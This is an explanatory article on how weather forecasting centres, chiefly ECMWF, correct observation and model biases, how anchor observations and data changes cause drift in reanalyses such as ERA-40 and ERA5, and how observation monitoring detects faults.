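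VarBC worked well on data from the American satellite NOAA-9. The bias in one of the satellite's microwave channels changed abruptly on 1 November 1986 and again on 4 December, possibly because of solar flares. When ECMWF later ran these data through VarBC, quality control at first rejected most of the channel's readings, but the rest were enough to start adjusting the bias estimate. That adjustment brought more readings within the accepted range, and most returned over the next few days. The random scatter in the readings hadn't changed, so they were probably still useful.

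This was a favourable case because the jumps were sudden and the background gave a steady reference. VarBC can also find less dramatic faults. Dee and Uppala report in *Variational bias correction in ERA-Interim* that it identified calibration errors in the same type of microwave instrument during a reconstruction of the weather from 1989 to 2004.

### When the correction goes to the wrong source

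VarBC assumes that the background has no bias of its own. Suppose instead that the background is always 1 degree too warm and the observations are right. With B and R both 1, the gain is 0.5, and an analysis that ignores bias is off by 0.5. VarBC, with V at 0.5 as before, gives these average results if the model returns to being 1 degree too warm before every cycle:

| Cycle | Estimated observation bias | Error of the analysis | Corrected observation minus analysis |
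|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 5 | −0.67 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| 10 | −0.89 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 20 | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Each cycle restarts the temperature estimate from the biased background but carries over the bias estimate, so the lasting difference between model and observations ends up entirely in the bias estimate. The analysis is then off by the full 1 degree, and the residuals (the differences that remain after the correction) are almost zero.

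If the model had been right and the instrument had read 1 degree too low, the estimated bias and the residuals would have been identical. Only the error of the analysis would have changed, from −0.40 to almost zero, and nobody can observe that error. A tighter constraint would slow the false correction but wouldn't stop it.

The table also holds the background's bias at 1, but in a running system each forecast starts from the last analysis. Suppose the model adds half a degree of warm bias per cycle. An analysis that ignores bias and has a gain of 0.5 would keep the background's bias at 1, because each correction removes the half degree that the next forecast adds. Once VarBC has attributed the difference to bias in the observations, the corrections no longer remove any of the model's bias, and the error grows until the model reaches the climate it would produce without corrections.

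In ECMWF's test on data from April 2004, VarBC misattributed a bias, though the results were mostly good. The average residuals almost disappeared, quality control accepted more data, and forecasts for Europe and North America improved. For most channels, the next short forecast also fitted the satellite data better.

The most notable exception was channel 14 of the microwave instrument AMSU-A, the channel whose innovations had indicated a model bias in the stratosphere. ECMWF knew that the channel's readings were much less biased than the model at that height, but VarBC attributed the model's bias to the readings, and the fit of the next forecast got worse. Dee warned that this can shift the data in the wrong direction and reinforce the model's bias. The remedy was to exempt the channel from this correction, as ECMWF's operational system already did.

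Forecasts of tropical temperatures about 12 kilometres up also became less accurate when checked against balloon readings. Dee suspected the same cause.

Small residuals are therefore poor evidence that a bias correction is right, because the method produces them whichever source is biased. In the ECMWF test, the next forecast revealed the problem, but this check can fail. In the worked case, the forecasts come to match the corrected observations too, and only a comparison with uncorrected data would still show the 1-degree difference.

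The choice of coefficients gives some protection, because VarBC can only absorb a model error that its bias formula can reproduce. Fowler, Francis and colleagues (2025) explain in *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* that designers avoid quantities for which they expect the model to be biased, such as humidity, and prefer large-scale averages of temperature. VarBC would still absorb a constant bias like the one in the worked case.

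### Anchor observations

An *anchor observation* is a trusted observation that the system uses without bias correction. Suppose the worked case gains an unbiased anchor with an error variance of 1. The bias-corrected observations eventually agree with the analysis on average, so they no longer move it. Only the anchor then pulls the analysis away from the background, which is 1 degree too warm. The anchor's gain is 0.5, so the error of the analysis falls from 1 degree to 0.5 degrees.

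That is no better than the analysis that ignored bias. The other observations also keep a false bias estimate of −0.5, even though they were right from the start. The anchor prevents the system from following the model completely, but it doesn't undo the damage from the false correction.

*The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) lists the main anchors in use. They include weather balloon readings, which staff first correct for the effects of radiation; radio occultation, which estimates temperature from how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites; and some satellite channels, such as channel 14 of AMSU-A.

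The system's operators decide which observations count as anchors, and they can be wrong. If the anchor in the worked case read 0.4 too warm, the analysis error would be 0.7 instead of 0.5. A more precise anchor would get more weight, so its bias would also do more harm.

#### How many anchors

Francis and colleagues found no minimum number of anchors. In the worked case, with the background's bias held at 1, four independent anchors reduce the error to 0.2 and nine reduce it to 0.1. Eyre's *Observation bias correction schemes in data assimilation systems* (2016) showed with a single variable that the bias in the analysis approaches the model's bias as anchors become scarcer.

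Making the anchors more precise has the same effect as adding more of them. But even with anchors at every point of the model, the corrections would still contain some of the model's bias unless the anchors had no random error.

Francis and colleagues also ran a simplified 40-variable model of the atmosphere, with a small constant error, for 200 cycles. The bias in the state levelled off after about 20 cycles, but the bias in the observation correction took about 90. Each cycle represented about seven and a half hours, so the correction kept getting worse for weeks after the state had settled, which a short trial could easily miss.

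#### Where they need to be

Anchors work best when they measure the same variables, in the same places, as the observations that need correction. Otherwise, they can inform the correction only through the correlations between background errors. Francis and colleagues tested this by arranging the 40 variables in a ring, with anchors at the odd positions and biased observations at the even ones. They then added a bias of 0.3 to the background in different places.

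Stronger correlations made the anchors more useful when the model was biased everywhere, but when it was biased only at the even positions, where there were no anchors, the false correction remained significant however strong the correlations were. Upper-tropospheric humidity is at risk of the same false correction because models have known biases in it and few balloons measure it well.

Anchors can even spread a bias. Suppose the model is too warm over land but right over the sea, and the only anchors are balloons over land. Their readings correctly lower the model's land temperature. If the system treats errors over land and sea as strongly correlated, it lowers the sea temperature too. Accurate satellite readings over the sea now look too warm, so VarBC corrects them for a bias they don't have. In the ring experiment, this effect grew as the correlations became stronger.

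#### When they need to arrive

The timing of anchor readings matters because a model's bias builds up during the assimilation window. Suppose the model starts the window at the right temperature but is 1 degree too warm by the end, when a satellite passes over. An anchor reading at the end would show that the model had become too warm. An anchor reading at the start would match the model, so the system could easily attribute the later difference between the model and the satellite to an error in the satellite data.

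Fowler and colleagues compared three arrangements of the anchors and satellite readings in the same simplified atmosphere, this time with a deliberately large model error. The satellite bias estimates were most accurate when the anchors came at the end of the window and the satellite readings came halfway through, and least accurate when the two were swapped. In one test of the swapped order, the satellite readings had a true bias of 0.5, and the anchors' random error was twice the satellite's. By the third cycle, the average bias estimate had fallen below zero, so the scheme was making the readings worse on average.

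Very precise late anchors have a drawback. If the model gains 1 degree of false warmth over the window, it can finish at the right temperature only by starting 1 degree too cold, so fitting the anchors at the end makes the analysis at the start wrong. With very precise anchors, the reversed order gave the worst bias estimates but the smallest bias in the starting state. With less precise anchors, it was worst on both measures because the false corrections fed back into the state.

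Most weather balloons go up around 00:00 and 12:00 UTC, about three hours into each of ECMWF's twelve-hour windows. Radio occultation helps cover the rest of each window, but it has supplied large numbers of readings only since 2006. For reconstructions of earlier weather, Fowler and colleagues suggest choosing the windows so that more of the available anchors fall near the end.

A common measure of an observation's value can make anchors look less important than they are. It estimates how much each group of observations in an analysis reduced the error of the next forecast, but it leaves out the gradual benefit of keeping other instruments' corrections accurate. In the tests by Fowler and colleagues, halving the number of anchors always hurt the forecasts more than halving the bias-corrected observations, yet the measure sometimes ranked the bias-corrected observations higher. A centre that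 relied on the measure to decide what to cut could remove the observations that its other data depend on.

### Attributing the error to the model

A system can also estimate the model's bias and subtract it from each background. Dee tried this in a toy example with unbiased observations. Without the correction, the average error was 0.21 or 0.11, depending on how often observations arrived. Because of this dependence, a change in the observing network can look like a change in climate. With the correction, the average error fell to 0.02 in both cases, but the model still produces the bias in its next forecast.

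*Weak-constraint 4D-Var* tries to correct the error as it arises, whereas ordinary 4D-Var treats the model as perfect during the window. The weak-constraint version adds a correction as the model runs and estimates that correction together with the starting state. Another penalty term limits the correction's size and shape. If the model warms by 0.1 degrees too much at every step, the right correction is −0.1 per step, and the analysis no longer has to start too cold to fit a late anchor.

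ECMWF uses the method in the stratosphere. Francis and colleagues attribute its recent success there to two conditions. The model's biases extend over larger areas than the errors in the starting state, which makes the two easier to separate, and there are many radio occultation readings to serve as anchors. Fowler and colleagues note that very few centres have managed to use the method, because model biases are complex and their expected form is extremely hard to specify in advance.

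The method can make the opposite mistake to VarBC's and attribute an instrument's bias to the model. Suppose the model is right and an instrument starts reading 1 degree too low. A false cooling term in the model can explain those readings as well as an instrument bias can. If the system adds that term, it makes the model worse to fit faulty data, and could carry the error to places the instrument never measured. Dee warns that the risk of correcting the wrong source grows as a system gains more ways to adjust itself, for example when it estimates model errors and satellite biases together. It isn't clear that any set of constraints can always separate model errors from instrument biases.

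Anchors are still necessary when a system corrects both biases. Francis's thesis on this combination describes anchors as the frame of reference for estimating the biases. Fowler and colleagues report that, in preliminary tests, estimates of both biases were again most accurate when the anchors came late and the satellite readings came earlier.

Dee advises that if forecasters know there is a bias but aren't sure of its source, it may be safest not to correct it. In the worked case, the average innovation is −1, so suppose that either the background is 1 degree too warm or the observations are 1 degree too low. An analysis with a gain of 0.5 that ignores the bias is off by half a degree either way. Correcting the bias leaves no error if the forecasters choose the right source and an error of 1 degree if they choose the wrong one. The usual measure is the average squared error, which is 0.25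 if they ignore the bias and equal to the probability of choosing the wrong source if they correct it. Correction is therefore better only if they are more than 75% sure of the source.

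## How do slow drifts pass for real change?

A constant bias has little effect on a trend. If a temperature record is always half a degree too warm, the difference between 1970 and 2000 is still right. But if the bias changes, the record will show warming or cooling that never happened. *Drift* is a slow change in a system's estimates that does not reflect a change in the world or in its operators' intentions. It can occur even when every instrument is accurate and nobody has touched the model, because more data have started to arrive.

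### How accurate thermometers create a false trend

Suppose a model adds half a degree of false warmth in every cycle, and unbiased thermometers correct it. With B and R both 1, a single thermometer gives a gain of 0.5, and the analysis settles at half a degree too warm. The average of two thermometers has half the error variance, so the gain rises to 0.67 and the bias falls to 0.25. Adding more thermometers continues the pattern:

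| Thermometers | Gain | Bias in the analysis | Average innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.13 | −0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.06 | −0.56 |

If the number of thermometers doubled every ten years while the true temperature stayed the same, the analyses would cool by 0.44 degrees over thirty years. The innovations would shrink over the same period, so staff who watched them would correctly conclude that the system was improving. The error only matters when somebody compares decades. A model that runs too cold would produce a false warming in the same way.

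Dee's toy example, with its average errors of 0.21 and 0.11, shows this effect in an artificial record from 1950 to 2000. The observations are sparse at first and dense later, so the record contains a drop of 0.10 that never happened. Subtracting the estimated model bias removed the drop because the method attributed every lasting difference to the model, which was correct in this example.

### Running the past through one system

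Daily weather analyses are poorly suited to detecting this kind of drift because forecasting centres keep improving their models and methods, and each improvement can shift the analyses. Uppala, Kållberg and colleagues (2005), in *The ERA-40 re-analysis*, report that researchers who used the daily analyses often had trouble finding out what had changed, when, and with what effect.

*Reanalysis*, which researchers proposed in 1988, runs decades of stored observations through one fixed, up-to-date version of the system. Any jump in the results must then come from the weather or the data, not from an upgrade. Staff can also rerun the same months without some of the data to see what difference those data made.

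A fixed system also helps to show why forecasts have improved. Since 1980, ECMWF's daily forecasts have improved much more than forecasts that start from its ERA-40 reanalysis. Uppala and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from better methods, better models and higher resolution, not better observations.

The data that go into a reanalysis still change over time, however. The IPCC's *3.4.1.3 Reanalyses*, part of the UN climate panel's 2007 assessment, notes that reanalysis compensates for only some of the effects of changes in the observing system. ERA-40, which covers September 1957 to August 2002, received practically no satellite radiances before 1973, about 35,000 a day between 1973 and 1978, and about 181,000 a day between 1991 and 2001. Over the whole period, balloon soundings with temperature readings fell from about 1,800 a day to 1,500.

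Bengtsson, Hagemann and Hodges (2004), in *Can climate trends be calculated from reanalysis data?*, estimated how much of ERA-40's warming came from the change in data. They used a rerun of three recent seasons without satellite data to imitate the older network. The lower atmosphere came out 0.16 degrees colder because the model had a cold bias and fewer observations were correcting it. Adjusting the years before 1972 by that amount, and leaving out 1972 to 1978, reduced the warming trend for 1958 to 2001 from 0.14 to 0.10 degrees per decade. The estimate is rough because it applies the result of three seasons to fifteen years, and the ground network had also changed.

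The same rerun, which left out satellite data, explained an apparent increase in the energy of the world's winds. In ERA-40, that energy shows no significant trend before or after 1979, but it is about 4% higher in the later period. The rerun's values were also about 4% lower than the full version's. A straight line through all the years slopes upward, although the only change was a step in 1979, when a much larger observing system came into use.

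### ERA-40's wrong correction and its wet tropics

ERA-40 used a fixed bias correction for each satellite, which staff revised only if an instrument's readings jumped. They applied the wrong correction to NOAA-4, an American weather satellite. From January 1975 to September 1976, the background about 20 kilometres up was roughly 1 degree too warm compared with balloon readings, averaged over stations south of 25°N. The jump was smaller in the north, which had more balloons.

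The comparison came from Haimberger (2005), *Homogenization of radiosonde temperature time series using ERA-40 analysis feedback information*. A station's temperatures can jump when it switches to a new type of instrument, and Haimberger wanted to find such jumps in the balloon records by using ERA-40's background as the reference. But the reference also had jumps. To find them, Haimberger averaged the difference between the background and the balloons over about 900 stations. New equipment at one station hardly changes that average, but a bad satellite correction shifts it because it affects most stations at once.

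Haimberger then corrected the background by subtracting its average difference from the balloons, with larger adjustments where balloons were scarce. The corrected background was used to check and correct each station's record. This method depends on station faults being local, but some affect many stations at once. Between 1986 and 1990, Australia and many Pacific islands introduced the same new instrument, which shifted the average for the whole region south of 25°N.

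The same comparison revealed a slower error. Between 1989 and 2001, ERA-40's background south of 25°N warmed by 0.65 degrees per decade relative to the balloons. The likely cause was too much tropical rain in ERA-40, which came from the growing supply of satellite humidity data. Haimberger's adjustment cut the relative warming to 0.09 degrees per decade.

Uppala and colleagues describe how this happened. ERA-40 used the satellite humidity data only where the sky was free of cloud or rain. The model was too dry there, so the analysis added moisture. It also spread some of the moisture to neighbouring areas already close to saturation, where it fell as rain. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, and the extra heat probably strengthened the tropical circulation. That would have dried the clear areas further, so the analysis would have added moisture again when it used the next satellite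 data.

Rain over the tropical oceans in the first six hours of each forecast rose from less than 5 millimetres a day before mid-1991 to about 6 towards the end of the record. In the same forecasts a day later, it stayed at about 5. The excess therefore came from the corrections and faded as the model ran without them. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 made the problem worse, because volcanic particles affected the infrared readings just as a new satellite was coming into service.

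In *ERA-40 hydrological cycle*, Kållberg credits the discovery to monitoring at ECMWF and especially to a Max Planck group in Hamburg that studied the global water cycle. *An overview of the ERA-40 analyses*, also by Kållberg, reports that staff looked for the cause by reanalysing January 1993 twice, once without one type of microwave data and once without any satellite radiances. But leaving out the satellite data would not have been a good remedy. Uppala and colleagues found that these data made estimates of water vapour over the tropical oceans more accurate, even while causing false rain.

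ECMWF instead changed how it selected and screened the infrared data, starting with the analyses for 1997. This reduced the rain until data from additional instruments increased it again. The change also removed a cold bias over the polar sea ice that had affected the analyses from 1989 to 1996. ECMWF had a deadline and did not rerun those years, so the Arctic seems to warm abruptly in 1997. Screen and Simmonds (2011) showed in *Erroneous Arctic Temperature Trends in the ERA-40 Reanalysis* that this break significantly exaggerates the Arctic warming trend.

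### ERA5 and the error settings of a later period

ERA5, a newer ECMWF reanalysis, used a 2016 version of the forecasting system. One of the system's settings describes how background errors in different places are correlated, like the correlation that let a thermometer in St Andrews correct the forecast for Edinburgh. ECMWF had estimated these correlations from recent data, but they gave unacceptably poor results for 1979. Staff therefore made a second set from 1979 data and used it for 1979 to 1999. A separate production run, for 2000 onwards, kept the first set.

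Simmons, Soci and colleagues (2020), in *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1*, explain why this made the lower stratosphere too cold from 2000 to 2006. The model has a cold bias there, which balloon readings should have corrected, but in the recent set errors were correlated over shorter distances. About 30 kilometres above the tropical Pacific, the correlation between temperature errors fell to 37% within 260 kilometres, compared with 425 kilometres in the 1979 set. The system also used larger error estimates for the balloon readings than its predecessor, ERA-Interim. Each balloon therefore made only a small correction over a small area, while the model's bias extended over much of the globe.

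The balloons had too little influence to anchor the satellite bias corrections, so the cold model anchored them instead. VarBC attributed too much warm bias to the satellites and adjusted their readings towards the model. The problem largely ended in 2006, when a new group of satellites, COSMIC, began supplying large amounts of radio occultation data. With enough of this data to anchor the corrections, the choice between the two sets of correlations mattered much less.

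Simmons and colleagues plot the bias in the lower stratosphere month by month but don't give a single figure for it. They report that, higher up, the change of settings at the start of 2000 lowered the global average temperature by about 3 degrees near 48 kilometres and raised it by a similar amount near 35 kilometres, where the model's bias is warm.

Two comparisons exposed the error. From 2000 to 2006, ERA5's background was much colder than the balloon readings, and ERA5 disagreed with ERA-Interim and with Japanese and American reanalyses. The error was also easier to see because ERA5's temperatures shifted abruptly at the start of 2000, exactly where ECMWF had joined the two production runs. In the upper stratosphere, the effect of the settings then faded over several years as newer data arrived, and this kind of gradual return is much harder to tell from a real trend. ECMWF had noticed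 problems during production but could not fully address them before it released the data.

The remedy was ERA5.1, a rerun of 2000 to 2006 with the 1979 correlations. It fits the balloon readings in the lower stratosphere about as well as ERA-Interim, and its stratospheric humidity is better. A separate change in the use of ozone data removed falsely high values near the South Pole in the winters of 2003 and 2004. In the lower and middle troposphere, where most weather happens, the rerun made very little difference.

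ERA5.1 uses the same model as ERA5, so the model's cold bias remains. The rerun does not join perfectly with ERA5 at the end of 2006. Simmons and colleagues judged the combined record less reliable than ERA-Interim in the upper stratosphere for all but the last ten or so years. At around 40 kilometres, ERA5 and the Japanese reanalysis differed by as much as 6 to 8 degrees early in the record, and still by 4 to 5 degrees in its last few years. ERA5 also has odd temperatures there around 1985, and Simmons and colleagues had not found the cause.

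### Small steps and a moving reference

ERA-40 produced an analysis every six hours, or about 14,600 in a decade. Its false warming of 0.65 degrees per decade therefore averaged less than a twenty-thousandth of a degree per analysis, and only about 0.005 degrees per month. By comparison, the background and a single balloon reading commonly differ by a degree or more.

Comparing analyses that are years apart makes accumulated drift easier to see, but only if the reference has stayed the same, and inside an assimilation system it usually hasn't. Each forecast starts from the last analysis, and the satellite corrections are adjusted to fit the forecasts, so the forecasts and corrected readings can drift together and still agree. In ERA5, the corrected satellite readings agreed with a model that was too cold because variational bias correction (VarBC) had made the readings colder.

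The NOAA-9 fault of November 1986, which VarBC later handled well, caused a similar problem in ERA-15, ECMWF's first long reanalysis. Uppala, Kelly and colleagues report in *Experience in estimation of biases in ECMWF reanalyses* that staff did not notice the fault at the time. ERA-15's correction relied on observed values and changed every month, so it compensated for the falsely cold readings. From then on, ERA-15 was too warm in the lower tropical atmosphere, which made it unsuitable for studying trends. Such faults are easier to detect when several satellites are in orbit together, because a drifting instrument's readings then differ from those of the other satellites as well as from the model.

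Replacing one anchor with another can also cause drift. In August 1998, ERA-Interim switched from one uncorrected satellite channel to a newer one as its anchor in the upper stratosphere, and its temperature estimate near 48 kilometres rose by about 5 degrees. ERA5 used the old and new channels together until the last of the older instruments stopped supplying data in 2006. This made the first jump smaller but spread the change over nearly eight years. Users who need a smooth record may prefer that, but a jump on a known date is much easier to recognise and remove than a gradual change.

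Observations that the system never used make a better reference, because they cannot have drifted with it. *Assessing reanalysis quality with early sounders Nimbus-4 IRIS (1970) and Nimbus-6 HIRS* compared ERA-40 with data from two early research satellites. The comparison suggested that ERA-40 had warmed too much between August 1970 and August 1975, possibly because of changes in its data, including the known error in its satellite corrections.

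A system can also mistake a real change for drift. The Pinatubo eruption warmed the lower stratosphere, but ERA-Interim's model did not include the volcanic particles, so its forecasts did not account for the warming. VarBC treated part of the warming in the satellite data as a new instrument bias and removed it, so ERA-Interim underestimated the warming. ERA5's model does include particles from major eruptions, and its temperatures after Pinatubo match the balloon readings better.

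## How do forecasting centres watch their data and their model?

Researchers found most of the drifts in ERA-40 and ERA5 by comparing long stretches of stored data, but a centre that issues forecasts every day has to notice a fault much sooner. ECMWF has used an automatic checking system for this since 2008 (Dahoui, *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF*, 2014). The system began with satellite data. *Recent developments in the automatic checking of Earth system observations* (Dahoui, Bormann and colleagues, 2020) describes an upgrade that extended it to all the observations that ECMWF's atmosphere, ocean and land systems assimilate.

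The system watches summary statistics for whole groups of readings, such as all those from one channel of one satellite instrument. Quality control inside the assimilation judges single readings. For most channels, the statistics are the number of observations, the average innovation, the standard deviation of the innovations, and the size of the bias correction. A falling count can mean that an instrument has failed or that screening has started to reject its data. A shift in the average innovation suggests a bias, and a larger standard deviation suggests more noise. The system also tracks the bias correction because VarBC can hide a shift in the average innovation.

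### From a statistic to a warning

After each assimilation cycle, the 2020 version of the system works through these steps:

1. It calculates the latest statistics for each instrument, channel and region.
2. It compares them with *soft thresholds*, which it derives from the past ten days, leaving out the last two. These detect sudden changes. Before setting them, it drops extreme values and keeps those between the 10th and 80th percentiles.
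3. It compares satellite statistics with *hard thresholds* as well. These detect slow drift, and the system resets them only about every three months, to follow the seasons.
4. It gives each warning a severity level.
5. It removes warnings about known issues, using several ignore lists.
6. It merges duplicates, stores the warnings in a database, and sends them to staff according to the data types and severity each person has chosen.

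In the 2014 version, the soft thresholds were 5 standard deviations from the mean. A statistic more than 7.5 standard deviations away counted as "considerable" and one more than 10 away as "severe". The limits have to be this wide because the system checks so many statistics. If it checked 10,000 healthy ones against limits of 2 standard deviations, chance alone would produce about 450 false alarms per cycle. The 2020 version calculates severity from the distances to the mean and to the nearest threshold. A severe warning that has occurred more than six times in ten days becomes "severely persistent".

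Staff keep one ignore list by hand, for things like planned outages. Another is based on each source's long-term reporting pattern, so that a balloon station that reports once a day doesn't count as missing between reports. A third stops warnings about missing or recently blocked data after a few days. If the data come back into use, the system checks their quality again.

People decide whether to remove a source. According to ECMWF's page of live alerts, scientists investigate each event and act when necessary, usually by adding the source to a blocklist. ECMWF's log for 2025 includes an emergency block on CrIS, an infrared instrument on the American satellite NOAA-21, from 3 to 26 March. In June, ECMWF blocked all the data from an instrument called AIRS because of noise in one channel, which the system used to detect clouds for the others. In October, it stopped using data from the Arctic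 Weather Satellite for eleven days after the data's biases shifted unexpectedly.

The assimilation system can sometimes replace bad data. On 1 July 2015, a daily map from the UK Met Office showed sea ice in Hudson Bay and Baffin Bay that wasn't there. In a poster also called *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF*, Dahoui and Bormann report that the ECMWF analysis rejected the map and kept the previous day's ice.

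### Why soft thresholds come to accept a fault

Suppose a channel's average innovation has been steady at 0, then jumps to 1 degree and stays there. The soft thresholds are 5 standard deviations from the mean. For the first three days, the comparison period contains only healthy data, so the system keeps issuing warnings. On the fourth day, one of the eight days in the comparison period is faulty, but the system drops that day's values as extremes.

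On the fifth day, two of the eight days in the comparison period are faulty, more than the top fifth that the system drops. The remaining faulty values increase the standard deviation enough to push the upper threshold past 1 degree, and the warnings stop. By the eleventh day, the comparison period contains only faulty data, so repairing the instrument would set off an alarm.

A slow drift might never cross a soft threshold. If the average innovation rises by 0.01 degrees a day and normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, the latest value is about 0.065 degrees above the mean of the comparison period, but the threshold is at least 0.25 degrees above that mean. After 100 days, the innovation has risen by one degree without a warning. It would have crossed a hard threshold of 0.5 degrees after 50 days.

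Hard thresholds have gaps too. In 2020, they did not apply to weather stations, balloons or other measurements made on the spot, although Dahoui and colleagues planned to add some because the soft thresholds adapt so quickly to lasting changes. A drift that stays within the hard thresholds until the next reset could also shift them. Some faults last for years. In July 2025, ECMWF corrected the viewing angle it used for AMSR2, a microwave instrument. The angle had been wrong since February 2023, when the European satellite agency EUMETSAT made an undocumented change.

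### Is the instrument wrong, or the model?

A large innovation can come from the instrument, from the forecast, or from the calculation that turns the forecast into a predicted reading. The instrument was the source on 19 April 2013, when severe warnings appeared for several channels of ATMS, a microwave instrument on the American satellite Suomi NPP. ATMS calibrates its readings against a cold reference, its view of empty space. On parts of some orbits, the moon had entered that view and upset the calibration, which sharply increased the standard deviation of the innovations. ECMWF relied on the data provider to flag such readings, but the provider's method was still under development. Both later improved their screening.

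In early October 2018, the system issued similar warnings for a channel of the CrIS instrument on the same satellite, but this time the readings were good, and blocking the instrument would have removed accurate data. The large innovations were over Antarctica, where there was unusually little methane and the stratosphere was relatively warm. The channel is sensitive to methane, and according to ECMWF's monitoring page, the program that predicts infrared readings ignores variations in such gases. Over long records, the page adds, rising carbon dioxide can also change the innovations, even if the instrument and the temperature forecast are both stable.

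The location of the warnings helps separate these cases. Since 2020, the system has checked satellite data in five large regions as well as globally. Dahoui and colleagues treat a problem in every region as a data fault, because the same instrument flies over all of them. A warning in only one region, or in two neighbouring ones, suggests another cause. This rule fits the methane case well, but it would mislead if an instrument failed on only part of its orbit, as ATMS did.

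When ECMWF's parallel assimilations disagree more than usual in the affected area (a wide ensemble spread), the forecast there is uncertain and large innovations are less surprising. Agreement among independent instruments also suggests that the model is wrong, as it did for Dee. For example, when the stratosphere warms suddenly and the model lags, microwave and infrared channels on different satellites trigger warnings at the same time.

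Dahoui and colleagues combined these clues in a decision tree. For each warning, the program checks whether other datasets show the same pattern and whether the ensemble spread has risen, then compares the event with past cases. It then labels the warning "likely a data problem" or "likely a model/data assimilation problem". ECMWF was still adding the tree in 2020. In *Use of machine learning for the detection and classification of observation anomalies*, Dahoui (2023) still listed the operational system's inability to compare warnings across data types as a weakness.

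Sometimes the error is in the correction step itself. After ECMWF increased its model's resolution in 2010, the assimilation began intermittently rejecting large numbers of surface pressure readings over Europe. The analysis fitted these readings worse than the background did, so the corrections were moving the estimate away from the data. On 22 February 2012, the standard deviation of the differences from the readings was 73 pascals for the background and 88 for the analysis. This happened because the full-resolution forecast and the coarser calculation of the correction used different time steps, which made pressure waves travel differently in the two. ECMWF fixed the problem and added an automatic test to detect when the analysis fits worse than the background.

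### Testing the innovations against theory

The automatic checks compare each statistic with its own past, so they can't show whether the system was ever right. To test that, forecasters can check whether the innovations average zero, have a variance of B + R and show no pattern, as they would if the filter were correct.

In St Andrews, B was 2.25 and R was 1, so the predicted variance is 3.25. Suppose the innovations on ten mornings are 4, 2, −3, −4, 1, 3, −1, −3, 2 and −2 degrees. The *chi-square test* divides the square of each innovation by the predicted variance and adds up the results. The squares add up to 73, so the total is 73 / 3.25, or 22.5. With ten innovations, the total should be about 10.

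| Test | Result | Range in 95% of cases if the filter is right | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average innovation | −0.1 | −1.1 to 1.1 | A bias that the forecast and the thermometer share |
| Correlation between successive innovations | 0.04 | −0.6 to 0.6 | B and R wrong by the same factor, which leaves the gain unchanged |
| Chi-square | 22.5 | 3.2 to 20.5 | Errors in B and R that cancel in the sum |

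Only the chi-square test fails, because the average square is 7.3 instead of 3.25. The order of the innovations gives no sign that the gain is wrong. One explanation is that B and R are both too low by a factor of about 2.2. The filter's corrections would then be the right size, but its error estimates would be too small. Ten readings are too few to be confident of this.

The test becomes very strict when there are many readings. For 10,000 independent innovations, the total should be within about 3% of 10,000, so even a small error in B + R would make the filter fail. Weather centres are unlikely to know their errors that precisely, so for daily monitoring, comparing the total with last week's is more useful than running a test that the system fails every day. Innovations at neighbouring stations are also correlated, because the same forecast error affects both, so the full test has to use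 the whole matrix of predicted covariances.

A method that Desroziers and colleagues published in 2005 tries to estimate B and R separately. Dahoui, Abdallah and colleagues, in *Observations monitoring and related diagnostics*, a set of ECMWF slides from 2021, list it among the centre's checks. It uses the innovation together with the correction (analysis minus background) and the residual (observation minus analysis):

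average of correction × innovation = B

average of residual × innovation = R

average of correction × residual = variance of the analysis error

In St Andrews, the correction is 0.692 times the innovation and the residual is the remaining 0.308. The average squared innovation is 7.3, which gives estimates of 5.05 for B and 2.25 for R, both more than twice the assumed values. The estimated variance of the analysis error is 1.56, a standard deviation of 1.25 degrees, compared with the 0.83 degrees that the filter calculates.

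But these estimates depend on the gain the filter used. If somebody had swapped B and R by mistake, the gain would have been 0.308, and the same ten innovations would have given 2.25 for B and 5.05 for R. With one forecast and one thermometer, the method can correct the sum of B and R but not how that sum is divided between them.

A second thermometer next to the first would help to estimate B directly. A forecast error changes both innovations together, but each thermometer has its own random error, so the average product of the two innovations is an estimate of B. Real networks contain a lot of this information. The method still assumes that forecast errors and observation errors are unrelated, and according to the slides, its estimate of R works well only if B is properly specified.

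ECMWF also checks whether the ensemble spread is realistic by comparing the variance of the innovations with the sum of the ensemble's variance and R. This again tests only the sum, not each term separately.

### Checking against data the system did not use

An analysis always looks good when compared with the readings used to make it. In St Andrews, with B and R correct, the analysis typically differs from the thermometer by 0.55 degrees. That is less than the thermometer's own error of 1 degree, because the analysis has moved 69% of the way towards the reading. The analysis would typically differ by 1.3 degrees from an identical thermometer beside it that the system did not use.

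The unused thermometer also reveals a bias better. If the one in use read 1 degree too warm, its average residual would be only 0.31 degrees, while the unused one would show the full 0.69 degrees of bias in the analysis. The comparison with early research satellites that suggested ERA-40 had warmed too much worked this way.

Withholding good observations makes the forecast worse, so centres usually use comparisons that don't require it. One method is to compare a forecast with readings taken after it started. Those readings contain new random errors, but if they come from the same instruments as the data behind the forecast, they have the same biases.

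*Triple collocation* estimates the random errors of three independent sources that measure the same thing at the same place and time, without treating any of them as the truth. The error variance of source 1 is half of

(average squared difference between 1 and 2) + (the same for 1 and 3) − (the same for 2 and 3)

Suppose the average squared difference is 1.25 between balloons and aircraft, 0.75 between balloons and a forecast, and 1.5 between aircraft and the forecast. The error variance of the balloons is then half of 1.25 + 0.75 − 1.5, or 0.25. The same calculation gives 1 for the aircraft and 0.5 for the forecast. The formula fails if two of the sources share errors, which is a risk when the forecast started from an analysis that used the balloon and aircraft data. According to the slides, these shared errors tend to fade in longer forecasts.

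ECMWF can also test the effect of data by running the model without them. For its forecasts of air pollution and other atmospheric composition, it judges what assimilation adds by comparing the main run with a control run that assimilates no satellite data on composition. If the control run matched independent measurements better, assimilating the satellite data would be making the forecasts worse.

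Dahoui and Battino say in *A new observation dashboard* that ECMWF's automatic anomaly detection does not cover observations the centre receives but doesn't use, although these would be a natural source of independent checks. The dashboard only shows when such data stop arriving. According to the monitoring page, there is an exception for data whose bias VarBC estimates without letting them affect the analysis.

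### Machine-learned checks and the people who read them

In 2023, Dahoui described a new version of the checking system that replaces the thresholds with neural networks called autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses a series of statistics and then tries to reconstruct it. It is trained only on normal behaviour, so it reconstructs normal statistics well and abnormal ones badly. A large reconstruction error triggers a warning.

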